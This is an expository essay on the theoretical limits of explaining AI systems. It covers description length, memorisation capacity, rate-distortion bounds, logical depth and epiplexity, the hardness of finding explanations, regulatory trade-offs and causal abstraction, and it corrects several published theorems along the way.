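The length of the explanation depends on how much of the system's knowledge no short rule can generate, not on how many questions the system answers. A system that does a million wrap-around additions correctly can have a one-line explanation, because one rule generates all the answers. No short rule generates dates of birth, telephone numbers, the spellings of surnames, or who said what to whom, and language models store an enormous number of such facts. Step 3 of the argument is therefore very plausible for a completely faithful global explanation of a large language model. But this is because the model contains so many facts, and the same reasoning applies to a telephone directory, which few people would call incomprehensible even though it is also too long to take in.

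### How many bits a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a network can memorise by training transformers on random data. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so the networks could improve only by memorising. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models.

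Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for earlier work. The low figure comes from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and got 0.78 or 0.83 bits, depending on how one fits the line.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model and train for a new purpose. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This figure is a lower bound, in part because training was short and the measure ignores random sequences that the adapter has only partly learned. On some smaller models, the measure was zero for the largest datasets, although the adapters had learned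 the overall statistics of the sequences.

These experiments avoid Chaitin's limit on provable lower bounds, which is often no more than a few thousand bits, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who generate data at random know that the data are almost certainly incompressible, even though they can't prove it for any particular dataset. If a network with a billion parameters reproduces 3.6 billion random bits, a completely faithful explanation of the network almost certainly needs about 3.6 billion bits too. But someone who knows the bits were generated at random has nothing more to understand, as with a record of coin tosses.

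At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama-3.1-405B could store between 0.8 and 1.5 trillion bits, which is a fifth to a third of the size of its losslessly compressed file. This is a rough estimate of the model's capacity, not a measurement of what it has stored. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual examples and begins to generalise. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their results to Llama is an extrapolation. But even if patternless knowledge made up only one hundredth of the lower estimate of capacity, a completely faithful explanation would need more than a billion characters.

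Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations of capable systems. They recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given application, and that governments and companies make plans that assume explanations will always be incomplete. If an application can tolerate worse performance, however, a simpler model that people can explain completely may replace the original.

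The conclusion depends on the answers being complex, which Suzuki and Wang admit nobody can confirm by calculation. They call it a hypothesis and support it by noting that no program wrote good text until very large models came along. That is weak evidence, because a short program may exist that nobody has thought of. For a global explanation, the arbitrary facts in language models are a better reason to accept the hypothesis. For an explanation of a single response, the theorem gives little reason to abandon complete faithfulness. A better reason would be that complete faithfulness isn't what people want from such an explanation, since repeating the answer is completely faithful and explains nothing.

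### Explaining a network by its training

The theorems measure an explanation by its length, but a short, exact explanation can be just as hard to use as a long one. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess at a superhuman level without examples of human play. Its training program contained the rules of the game and made the system play against itself, adjusting the weights after each batch of games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the training method are simple to describe, yet the resulting weights take up megabytes.

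Suppose that training is reproducible, so that running the same program with the same random seed always produces the same weights, down to the last bit. (On real hardware this takes some care, because many chips work at once and the order in which they add numbers together can affect the rounding.) Then the training program, the rules and the seed determine every move that AlphaZero will make in every position. If f is AlphaZero's behaviour,

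K(f) ≤ length of the training program + length of the rules + length of the seed + c

If the program and rules came to 3,000 lines of 40 characters, they would be less than a million bits long at 8 bits a character, and a programmer could read them in a day or two. They meet the definition of a completely faithful explanation, because anyone with enough computers could run the training and then recompute what AlphaZero does in any position. AlphaZero therefore plays chess better than any human even though the Kolmogorov complexity of its behaviour is modest. So in its case step 3 of the argument is false, or at least much less plausible than the size of the weights would suggest.

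Perfect chess is even simpler to describe. A program that tried every possible continuation to the end of the game would always find the best move. It would need only a few lines on top of the rules, though no computer could finish running it. By the inequality for many questions, a short explanation is therefore enough to cover the best moves in any number of positions.

Still, someone who had read AlphaZero's training program wouldn't know why it gave up a bishop on move 23. The program explains why AlphaZero plays well, since training strengthened whatever led to wins, but it contains none of the strategy that AlphaZero learned. Suzuki and Wang anticipate part of this point by treating shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable. Their theorem remains true, but low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee that people can understand a system.

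Some neuroscientists view this kind of description more favourably. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their properties after training. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do well to study learning and development.

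If a network learned from a dataset, its description has to include the dataset as well as the code. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reviews the proposal to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm. It describes the dataset as an "undeniably non-compact" component, and raises the question of whether every account of how vision works will have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlphaZero avoids this problem because its training program generates all its games. But a language model learns from trillions of words of text, and a description that included the text would be longer than the weights.

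But a description of the training doesn't have to include all the data. In Finzi and colleagues' method, a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student. The sender also has a teacher, a network trained on the real data. At each step, the sender transmits a piece of text generated by the teacher, and both copies of the student train on it. The number of bits this takes is roughly the gap between the teacher's predictions and the student's. When the gap is small, the receiver needs very few bits to reproduce the text, because any typical sample from the teacher will do and the student can nearly generate one unaided. At the end the receiver has the trained student, so the total number of bits sent, plus a fixed amount for the program, is an upper bound on the student's complexity.

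### Counting the time as well as the length

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs, which is why AlphaZero's training program counts as a simple description of its play. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that accounts for running time, called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among those at most s bits longer than the shortest, where s is a chosen margin.

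A million repetitions of 01 are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a print command followed by the record, and that runs quickly too. A table of the best moves in every chess endgame with a few pieces is probably deep, because a program that computes it from the rules is short but slow, and one that contains the table is fast but very long. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep for the same reason. Nobody can be sure in either case, because someone might discover a program that is both short and fast.

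Bennett thought of an object's depth as the work that went into making it, work that its recipient doesn't have to repeat. By this measure, AlphaZero's weights are worth having even to somebody who already has the training program. But depth doesn't distinguish insight from mere labour. A program could scramble a short secret key for a year to produce a billion bits that look like coin tosses. These bits would presumably be deep, but a reader would find nothing in them to understand.

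Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to separate structure from apparent randomness for an observer with limited computing power. An observer with a limit T on running time can use any program that assigns a probability to the data within that time. The best description of the data is the program with the smallest sum of length and expected log loss. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is what Finzi and colleagues call the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

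For coin tosses, the best program gives heads and tails equal chances, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is as high as it can be. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. The output of a good cryptographic random number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and a short key produce all of it. But an observer with a realistic amount of time can't find the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that to such an observer the output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, like real coin tosses.

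They also tested the idea on cellular automata in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its value at the next step from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so any of them can be specified in 8 bits. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon made near-perfect predictions, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high.

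Each rule has a completely faithful explanation that fits on one line, such as "apply rule 54 forty-eight times". The three explanations are equally long and differ only in how much a learner can work out about the results without carrying out all the steps. Finzi and colleagues describe something similar in Conway's Game of Life, where a few rules about neighbouring cells produce patterns that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time could run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn about the patterns, which are not described in the rules.

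People have limited time, so a completely faithful explanation is of little use to them if it takes thousands of hours of computing to apply. Suzuki and Wang leave running time for future work, but a version of their inequality with a time limit follows quite easily. Suppose the explanation must let the interpreting program calculate the probability of each next word of an answer within one second. The decoder is then fast too, because it can recover the answer word by word without going through all possible answers. By the same reasoning as before, the sum of the log loss and the explanation's length can't fall much below the length of the shortest program that produces the answer at about that speed.

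Under this stricter standard, AlphaZero's weights qualify as an explanation, but its training program no longer does, because it has to run for thousands of hours before it yields the first move. It is an open question whether anything much shorter than the weights also qualifies, and the theory offers little help. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with high epiplexity exist if certain kinds of cryptography are possible, but the amount of epiplexity they can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the data's size (33 for a gigabyte).

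## Theorems about approximate explanations

By the complexity gap theorem, an explanation that is simpler than the system is wrong about at least one input. For many purposes that wouldn't matter if it were wrong rarely, or only by a little. Rao describes how much error people have to accept in exchange for a short explanation with two curves:

- ε_f(k) is the smallest error that an explanation of f can have if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k bits.
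- κ_f(δ) is the smallest complexity that an explanation of f can have if its error is at most δ.

The curves ε_f and κ_f contain the same information, because ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ). If error is the share of possible forms that an explanation gets wrong, then for the bank that makes a single exception to its rule about even numbers of yeses, ε_f(k) falls almost to zero as soon as k is large enough for the rule. It reaches zero when k is roughly 100 bits larger.

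### A coin toss for every input

The hardest functions to approximate are random ones. Suppose a bank's application form asks ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 1,024 possible completed forms, and the bank tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to approve it. A complete record of its decisions takes 1,024 bits. How many bits does an explanation need if it may give the wrong decision for up to a quarter of the forms?

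An obvious method is to store 512 of the decisions and guess the more common decision for the rest. At most half of the guesses are wrong, which is 256 forms, or 25%. A better method is to divide the forms into groups of three and store only the majority decision in each group. Three coin tosses all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise one differs from the majority, so the explanation gets an average of 0.75 forms wrong per group. The error rate is again 25%, but this method needs only 342 bits instead of 512.

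Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, gives the limit of what such methods can achieve. For fair coin tosses, if a share δ of the answers may be wrong (with δ no more than a half), the minimum number of bits per toss is

1 − H(δ), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

H(0.25) is about 0.81, so an error of 25% requires about 19% of the bits, or 193 out of 1,024.

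The limit comes from counting how many records one explanation can cover. An explanation is good enough for any record that differs from it on at most 256 forms, and fewer than 2^831 records do. Since there are 2^1,024 possible records, covering every record takes at least 2^193 different explanations, and numbering that many takes 193 bits. Shannon's theory also implies that, for long records, a collection of explanations not much larger than the minimum is enough. The table compares the limit with the number of bits needed to store some answers and guess the rest, ignoring the few extra bits for the program that does this.

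| Error allowed | Store some, guess the rest | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 5% | 922 bits | 731 bits |
| 10% | 819 bits | 544 bits |
| 20% | 614 bits | 285 bits |
| 25% | 512 bits | 193 bits |
| 40% | 205 bits | 30 bits |

These figures contradict one of Rao's theorems. It states that, for a random yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no variables, which has 2^n possible inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n) that every explanation of up to 2^n − n bits, less a constant, is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. For the bank with ten questions, this limit is about 1,014 bits less the constant. But storing 614 decisions and guessing the other 410 gives at most 205 errors, or 20%, whatever the coin tosses were. The constant doesn't explain the discrepancy, because with 20 questions there are over a million forms, the program's length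 is negligible, and the method still gets the error down to 20% with 60% of the bits.

The first step of Rao's proof is correct. If someone fixes an explanation before the bank tosses its coins, the chance that it is right on at least three quarters of the 1,024 forms is at most e^(−128), or about 2^(−185). Rao then uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are up to 2^1,015 explanations of at most 1,014 bits, so the bound is about 2^1,015 × 2^(−185) = 2^830. Rao asserts that the small factor outweighs the large one, but their product is far greater than 1. The bound is therefore useless, because every probability is at most 1.

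The same argument does work for shorter explanations. For explanations of up to 173 bits, the sum is less than 1 in 1,024, as the theorem requires. In general, the argument proves Rao's claim for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full record, which is close to the true limit of 19%. So short explanations of random functions are inaccurate, but the error starts to fall at a much shorter length than Rao thought.

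### Smooth functions

Many systems take numbers as inputs, and a small change in the input usually makes only a small change in the output. Rao considers L-Lipschitz functions of d numbers between 0 and 1, which are functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. To approximate one, he divides the space of inputs into a grid of small cells and records the output at the centre of each. With ten divisions along each side, two inputs give 100 cells and 100 inputs give 10^100.

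Rao concludes that the complexity of any reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the grid is only one way of writing an explanation, so its length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A function that always returns 0.7 is also L-Lipschitz, and it can be explained in one line however many inputs it has.

Rao also claims a lower bound, that every k-bit explanation has a worst-case error of at least some multiple of L/2^(k/d). The function that always returns 0.7 refutes this as well, since its one-line explanation has no error. The proof fails because the Lipschitz condition only limits how much a function can vary within a region, and Rao treats it as a guarantee that the function varies that much. Even if the bound were true, it would not show exponential growth, because the number of bits it requires for a given error is only proportional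 to d.

For the worst functions in the class, the length of an accurate explanation does grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. We can divide each side of the input cube into m parts, which gives m^d cells, and put a cone in each cell that points up or down according to a coin toss. The Lipschitz condition allows cones of height L/(2m). Two functions with different tosses then differ by L/m at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be closer than L/(2m) to both. An explanation that accurate therefore fits only one pattern of tosses, and nearly all patterns take about m^d bits to describe. With 100 inputs and ten parts per side, that is about 10^100 bits.

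No network that anyone can build computes a function like that, because a model's complexity is at most the size of its weights file plus a constant, however many inputs it has. The number of inputs may explain why a grid description of the model is impractically long, but it doesn't show that every other description is as long. Rao also proves a smaller upper bound for cases where the inputs that occur lie on a lower-dimensional surface. If data with 1,000 numbers per example lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in this bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

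His result on local explanations, which only have to hold within a distance r of one input, needs a similar correction. If r is at most δ/L, the output can't change by more than δ, so a single number is accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the ball into smaller balls and describes a program that looks up the right constant for each. He counts the bits for the radius and the error but leaves out the constants, of which there may be about (Lr/δ)^d. A large enough ball contains the whole input space, so a local explanation of it is a global explanation and has to cover the cones too. Local explanations are guaranteed to be short only in small neighbourhoods. If L is 10 and the tolerated error is 0.05, the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.005, and the explanation only has to state that the output near this input is about what it is at this input.

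In another theorem, Rao claims that a function can't transmit more bits of information about its input than there are bits in the shortest program for it, and he derives from this a minimum error for short explanations. But a program's length limits how much information it contains, not how much can pass through it. For example, the program `print(input())` is only 14 characters long, and it copies its input, so if it receives a million random bits it transmits all of them. It is also a short and perfect explanation of itself, which Rao's minimum error would rule out.

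### Regularity and residue

Rate-distortion theory counts the bits an explanation needs but doesn't distinguish which of them are enlightening. The 193-bit description that gets a quarter of the coin-toss bank's decisions wrong is no more enlightening than the full record. Two-part codes make this distinction by describing a pattern in the first part and whatever the pattern leaves open in the second. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a table of observations of the planets, which divides into the laws of gravity and the particular settings of the observations.

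The pattern takes the form of a set of strings, S, that contains the data x. Once someone knows S, they can pick out x by its position in the list of members, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. So

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c

Suppose a bank asks ten yes-or-no questions and approves a form when the number of yeses is even, but reverses its decision on 51 forms chosen at random. Let S be the set of all records that depart from the even-number rule on exactly 51 forms. One sentence describes S, and 288 more bits pick out the bank's record from the others in S. Almost certainly, no description of the record is much shorter than the sentence and the 288 bits together. An explanation that keeps the sentence and drops the 288 bits is wrong about 5% of the forms, but it omits nothing that anyone could have understood. For the coin-toss bank, S is the set of all possible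 records, and all 1,024 bits are residue.

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed to study how the residue shrinks as the pattern becomes more complex. His structure function, h_x(α), is the smallest value of log₂|S| among sets that contain x and have a complexity of at most α bits. The simplest set for which the two parts together are as short as K(x), give or take a constant, is called the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures all the regularity in x, and any further bits added to the pattern only describe noise. (The epiplexity of Finzi and colleagues is a similar division for an observer with limited computing time.)

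Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, apart from small logarithmic terms, the set that gives the data x its shortest two-part code at a given complexity is also the set that x fits best. x fits a set well if it is a typical member, with no simple property that singles it out from most of the others. They apply this to lossy compression. Over a slow connection, one can send the message that a picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The received picture has every drop in the wrong place, yet it may do just as well as the original, even though it could be a terrible approximation by Rao's measures of error.

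They also prove that the structure function can have almost any shape that the definitions allow. The fit may stay poor for a long time as the pattern grows and then become perfect with a few more bits. Rao suggests instead that additional complexity brings diminishing returns. He proves that the error curve eventually flattens, but this is trivial because the error is zero once k reaches K(f).

The suggestion can fail badly before that point. Suppose a bank tosses a coin for each of its 100 questions to decide whether the question counts, then approves everyone who answers yes to an even number of the questions that count. A full list of which questions count takes 100 bits and predicts every decision. If the list is wrong about even one question, it predicts the decision correctly on exactly half the forms. Other kinds of explanation hardly do better, since no single explanation can be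 right on more than 51% of the forms for more than 2,500 of the 2^100 possible lists. Fewer than 1 list in 6,000 therefore has an explanation of up to 75 bits that is that accurate.

For some strings, even the minimal sufficient statistic is nearly as complex as the string. If the behaviour of a superintelligent system were like that, an explanation that left out all the noise would still be too long to understand. In a language model, the regular part might be quite small, with arbitrary facts making up most of the complexity, or it might run to billions of bits. The theory doesn't determine which. We can keep looking for shorter two-part codes, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no procedure can converge on how good the fit is, from above or from below. So nobody can be sure that what looks like noise contains no further pattern.

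### When a small decision tree is enough

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines either the next question or the final verdict. Many researchers regard small trees as the standard example of an explanation that people can follow. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) asked when a tree built from a given stock of simple questions can approximate a more complicated concept. They measured a tree by its depth, the largest number of questions it can take to reach a verdict. Their standard is demanding because the approximation has to be possible whichever inputs are common.

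One of their examples is a disc. The concept is whether a point lies inside a circle with a radius of 1.

If the questions can only be about the point's height, no tree can reliably tell whether the point is inside the circle. Two points at the same height, one inside and one outside, get the same answer to every question, so a tree is wrong half the time if only those two points occur, equally often.

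If each question can test which side of any chosen straight line a point lies on, a tree can approximate the disc as closely as one likes. But the number of questions it needs has no upper limit, because it needs more lines as the points get closer to the circle.

If no points fall in a narrow band just outside the circle, the boundary of a polygon can fit inside the band, and a tree that checks each of the polygon's sides is never wrong. Eight sides are enough if the band's width is a tenth of the radius, and 23 are enough if it is a hundredth.

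Bressan and colleagues prove that if, for each level of accuracy, some limit on the depth of the tree holds for all distributions of inputs, then a single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy. This rules out intermediate cases, in which a concept needs a slightly deeper tree for each improvement in accuracy. The proof assumes a limit on how many points the questions can sort in every possible way (a finite VC dimension). The result holds because such a concept is a finite combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of the simple questions or of concepts that single questions can approximate arbitrarily well.

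The fixed depth may still be far too large for people. If each step of a tree can test only one answer, the even-number rule for 100 questions takes a tree of depth 100 with 2^100 endings. Any shallower tree is right only half the time when all forms are equally common. But if a step can test whether the number of yeses is even, one step is enough. The invariance theorem, by which a change of programming language saves at most a constant number of bits, doesn't apply to decision trees, because it requires a language in which one can define new terms. A system with no small tree may therefore have a short explanation in different terms.

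### Finding a short explanation

Bressan and colleagues do not consider how much computation it takes to find a good tree. A short explanation is useless if nobody can find it, and for many kinds of explanation the search is hard in a precise sense.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) gives a proof that can be illustrated with a loan application. Suppose a bank approves an applicant who answered yes to all 100 of its questions. One way to explain the decision is to find the fewest yeses she could have kept, changing the rest to no, and still got the loan. Now suppose the bank approves anyone who answers yes to every question, and also anyone whose first 99 answers solve a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, she needed every yes. If it has one, she could have kept only the yeses in the solution and changed her other answers, including the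 last, to no. So anyone with a fast method for finding the smallest explanation could use it to find out whether any such puzzle has a solution.

That problem is called satisfiability, and no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle. Most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. The same paper extends the result to random forests, boosted trees and simple neural networks.

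Sufficient reasons are hard to find for much the same reason. If a bank approves everyone except people whose answers solve the puzzle, then "the bank approves everyone" is a correct reason exactly when the puzzle has no solution. In *The computational complexity of understanding binary classifier decisions* (2021), Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that the chosen features only have to settle the decision with a given probability. They showed that the search is still infeasible in general, and that even getting reasonably close to the smallest set of features is hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the hardness result to decision trees. The answers along an applicant's path through a tree are always a sufficient reason for the verdict, so one reason is easy to find, but it may be much longer than necessary.

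Similar results hold for interpretability. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces some behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) found that many versions of this search are intractable even when an approximate answer would do, though some more modest versions are feasible.

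These results all concern the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large practical satisfiability problems, and trained networks may be easier to search than networks built around a puzzle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, presents a way to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Hardness of search is a separate obstacle from description length. A short explanation may exist even when it is hard to find, and a system with more computing power than people have could sometimes find one for them.

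### The regulatory trilemma

Rao argues from his theorems that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Regulators would have to limit how complex systems may be, tolerate some error, or accept that people won't understand the systems.

His proof takes a system whose complexity exceeds the human limit and notes that any explanation below the limit is wrong somewhere. He then claims that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows, relying on an earlier theorem that the worst-case error is at least the smallest possible difference between the right output and a wrong one. But that difference depends on the kind of output, not on the gap. If the outputs are yes and no, one wrong answer counts as the maximum error whether the explanation is ten bits too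 simple or ten billion. If the outputs can be any real number, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error.

Whether the trilemma holds depends on what "negligible" error means. If it means no wrong answers on any possible input, the trilemma holds but only restates the complexity gap theorem. If it means a low average error, the trilemma holds for some systems and not for others. The corrected theorem about random functions shows that the coin-toss bank has no short and accurate explanation. The bank that makes one exception to the even-number rule does have one, which is the rule itself, and more exceptions would make the bank's behaviour more complex without making the rule much less accurate.

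A weaker claim still holds, that a law allowing companies to use any function can't guarantee that every system in use will have a short and accurate explanation, because some functions have none. But this claim is about freedom to use complex functions, which Rao equates with capability. AlphaZero is very capable and has a short description, while the coin-toss bank has a long one and is useless as a lender. Suzuki and Wang's quadrilemma avoids this problem by treating the complexity of the environment and the quality of the system's performance as separate conditions. The other two conditions are that the explanation is interpretable and completely faithful. Besides partial explanations, they suggest using a simpler stand-in model as the explanation, which gives up complete faithfulness.

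Rao's practical advice depends little on the faulty mathematics. He recommends that regulations limit the complexity and error of explanations, with stricter error limits for riskier uses and different requirements for different purposes. He adds that a rule requiring an explanation of at most k bits with error at most δ is impossible to meet if k is below κ_f(δ), which is true by definition. He therefore wants regulators to check whether a requirement can be met before they impose it.

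Such an assessment can usually show only that the requirement is feasible, not that it is infeasible. A company can show feasibility by producing a good enough explanation. To prove infeasibility, it would have to show that κ_f(δ) is greater than k. Since K(f) is at least as large as κ_f(δ), this would also prove that K(f) is greater than k. Chaitin's theorem allows such proofs only for k up to a limit, often a few thousand bits, which is less than a page of text. If a regulator allows longer explanations, a company may have good grounds for saying that its system is too complex to explain, but it will probably never be able to prove it.

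## Explanations that leave out detail

A cubic metre of air contains more than 10^25 molecules. Nobody could record all their positions, and the record would soon be useless because each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out. Yet anyone can calculate that if the air in a sealed room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, its pressure will rise by about 3.5%. The calculation needs only the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero.

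Temperature and pressure are an abstraction of the gas, a description in fewer, coarser variables that still answers a chosen set of questions correctly. We can't locate any molecule from the temperature, but we can calculate the pressure almost exactly. Rate-distortion theory is about saving bits by tolerating small errors throughout, as in a blurred photograph, whereas an abstraction saves bits by leaving some questions unanswered. Hayek drew a similar distinction between principle and detail.

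### Why this rather than that

How much detail an explanation needs depends on the question, and a "why" question usually contains a contrast. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want to know why it refused her but approved her neighbour. Suppose they gave the same answers to 97 of the bank's 100 questions. The same network judged both, so the different verdicts must come from the other three answers. Yampolskiy objected to short explanations because the features they omit also contributed to the decision. The 97 shared answers did contribute to both decisions, and may even be why the other three mattered so much, but they don't distinguish her from her neighbour.

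A contrastive explanation can be accurate and still teach people very little. Suppose the bank that tossed a coin for every possible form approved one applicant and refused another whose form differed only on question 40. The first applicant would indeed have been refused if she had answered that question differently, but the same change might have the opposite effect for someone else, or none. People who ask why a network did something usually hope for an answer that applies to other cases, and such an answer exists only if the network's behaviour has some regularity.

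### Useful falsehoods

The calculation about the sealed room relies on the false assumption that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Such a deliberate distortion is called an idealisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, cites Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and other philosophers for what he describes as a consensus that idealised models can provide a high degree of understanding.

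Fleisher uses this to defend methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around an input. Critics call the results mere rationalisations, because the linear model works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher replies that the same is true of idealised models in science, and that understanding requires neither perfect accuracy nor a similar algorithm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth.

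The comparison shows that a false model can explain something, but not that any particular false model does. Physicists know why their false assumption does little harm. The molecules in ordinary air fill only about a thousandth of the space. (One could argue that this fact provides the understanding and the false assumption is just a convenience.) They also know when to stop relying on the assumption, for example when a gas is about to condense. Someone who fits a linear model to a network has to find out separately how far from the input the model can be trusted.

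Sullivan's earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes the bolder claim that complexity isn't what limits how much people can understand from a model. It starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins are scattered over a checkerboard and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin doesn't move just because it is in a minority. People don't have to follow each move to see how mild preferences could segregate a city. But to explain a real city with the model, they need evidence that its residents move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence link uncertainty.

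She then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order, so it is a poor guide to why people fall ill.
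- The last guesses people's sexual orientation from their photographs on dating sites. It picks up on grooming and on how people pose, so it lends no support to the biological theory that its makers hoped to confirm.

The opacity is the same in all three cases but the understanding differs, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference. Jensen (2025) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that this view has become common.

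Sullivan's claim, though, is about using a network to understand the world, which she explicitly separates from understanding how the network works, the subject of the four-step argument. These two kinds of understanding are also harder to separate than her examples suggest, because people had to discover that the dating-site network responds to grooming before they could tell that it was a bad guide to biology. Fleisher adds that a network would remain partly opaque even if people knew which features of the world it tracks, since those features are likely to be complicated and look arbitrary to humans.

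### The right answer for the wrong reason

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is much more critical of explanations that leave things out. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the system perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation instead of the system. This is close to Yampolskiy's dilemma, but Rudin concludes that people should build systems they can understand in the first place. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

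*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records. Fleisher thinks that people do have to trade accuracy against interpretability in image recognition and translation. Nobody has built a good language model out of a few readable rules.

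Rudin argues that an explanation which agrees with the system 90% of the time can't be trusted, because it is wrong the other 10% of the time. But anyone with access to the system can run it alongside the explanation and see whether the two agree on the case at hand. An explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason is harder to notice. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, with race as one of the factors, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses only age and criminal record.

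Changing one input at a time can expose this kind of mistake, while comparing outputs on ordinary cases won't. If the explanation is right, changing only a defendant's race should change the prediction.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction applies the same test to the inside of a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the example of a small network that receives four items. It should answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and no otherwise. A natural hypothesis is that it checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. To test the part about the first pair, researchers proceed as follows:

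1. They choose a map from the network to the hypothesis, which picks out the internal values that supposedly encode whether the first pair matches.
2. They run the network on an input such as A A B C. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
3. They run it on another input, such as D E F F, and record the internal values that the map picks out. These should now encode "no match".
4. They run A A B C again, but overwrite those values with the recorded ones. According to the hypothesis, the network should now treat both pairs as not matching and answer yes.
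5. They check whether it does.

The researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. If the hypothesis predicts the result of every such intervention, it is a causal abstraction of the network. The relation between a gas's temperature and its molecules is similar. Heating the gas and then measuring its temperature gives the same number as measuring the temperature first and calculating the effect of the heating.

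An explanation that passes this test can leave out nearly everything about the network and still be right about the variables it mentions. But how much passing the test shows depends on the map. The result for the first pair is rarely stored in a few neurons of its own, so researchers usually look for it in linear combinations of a layer's values. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, if any map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

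The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal values in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from those values and carry out the algorithm itself. After an intervention, it can look up internal values that will make the network give the required answer. Because the network contributes almost nothing, a similar map could interpret the molecules in a room as a game of chess.

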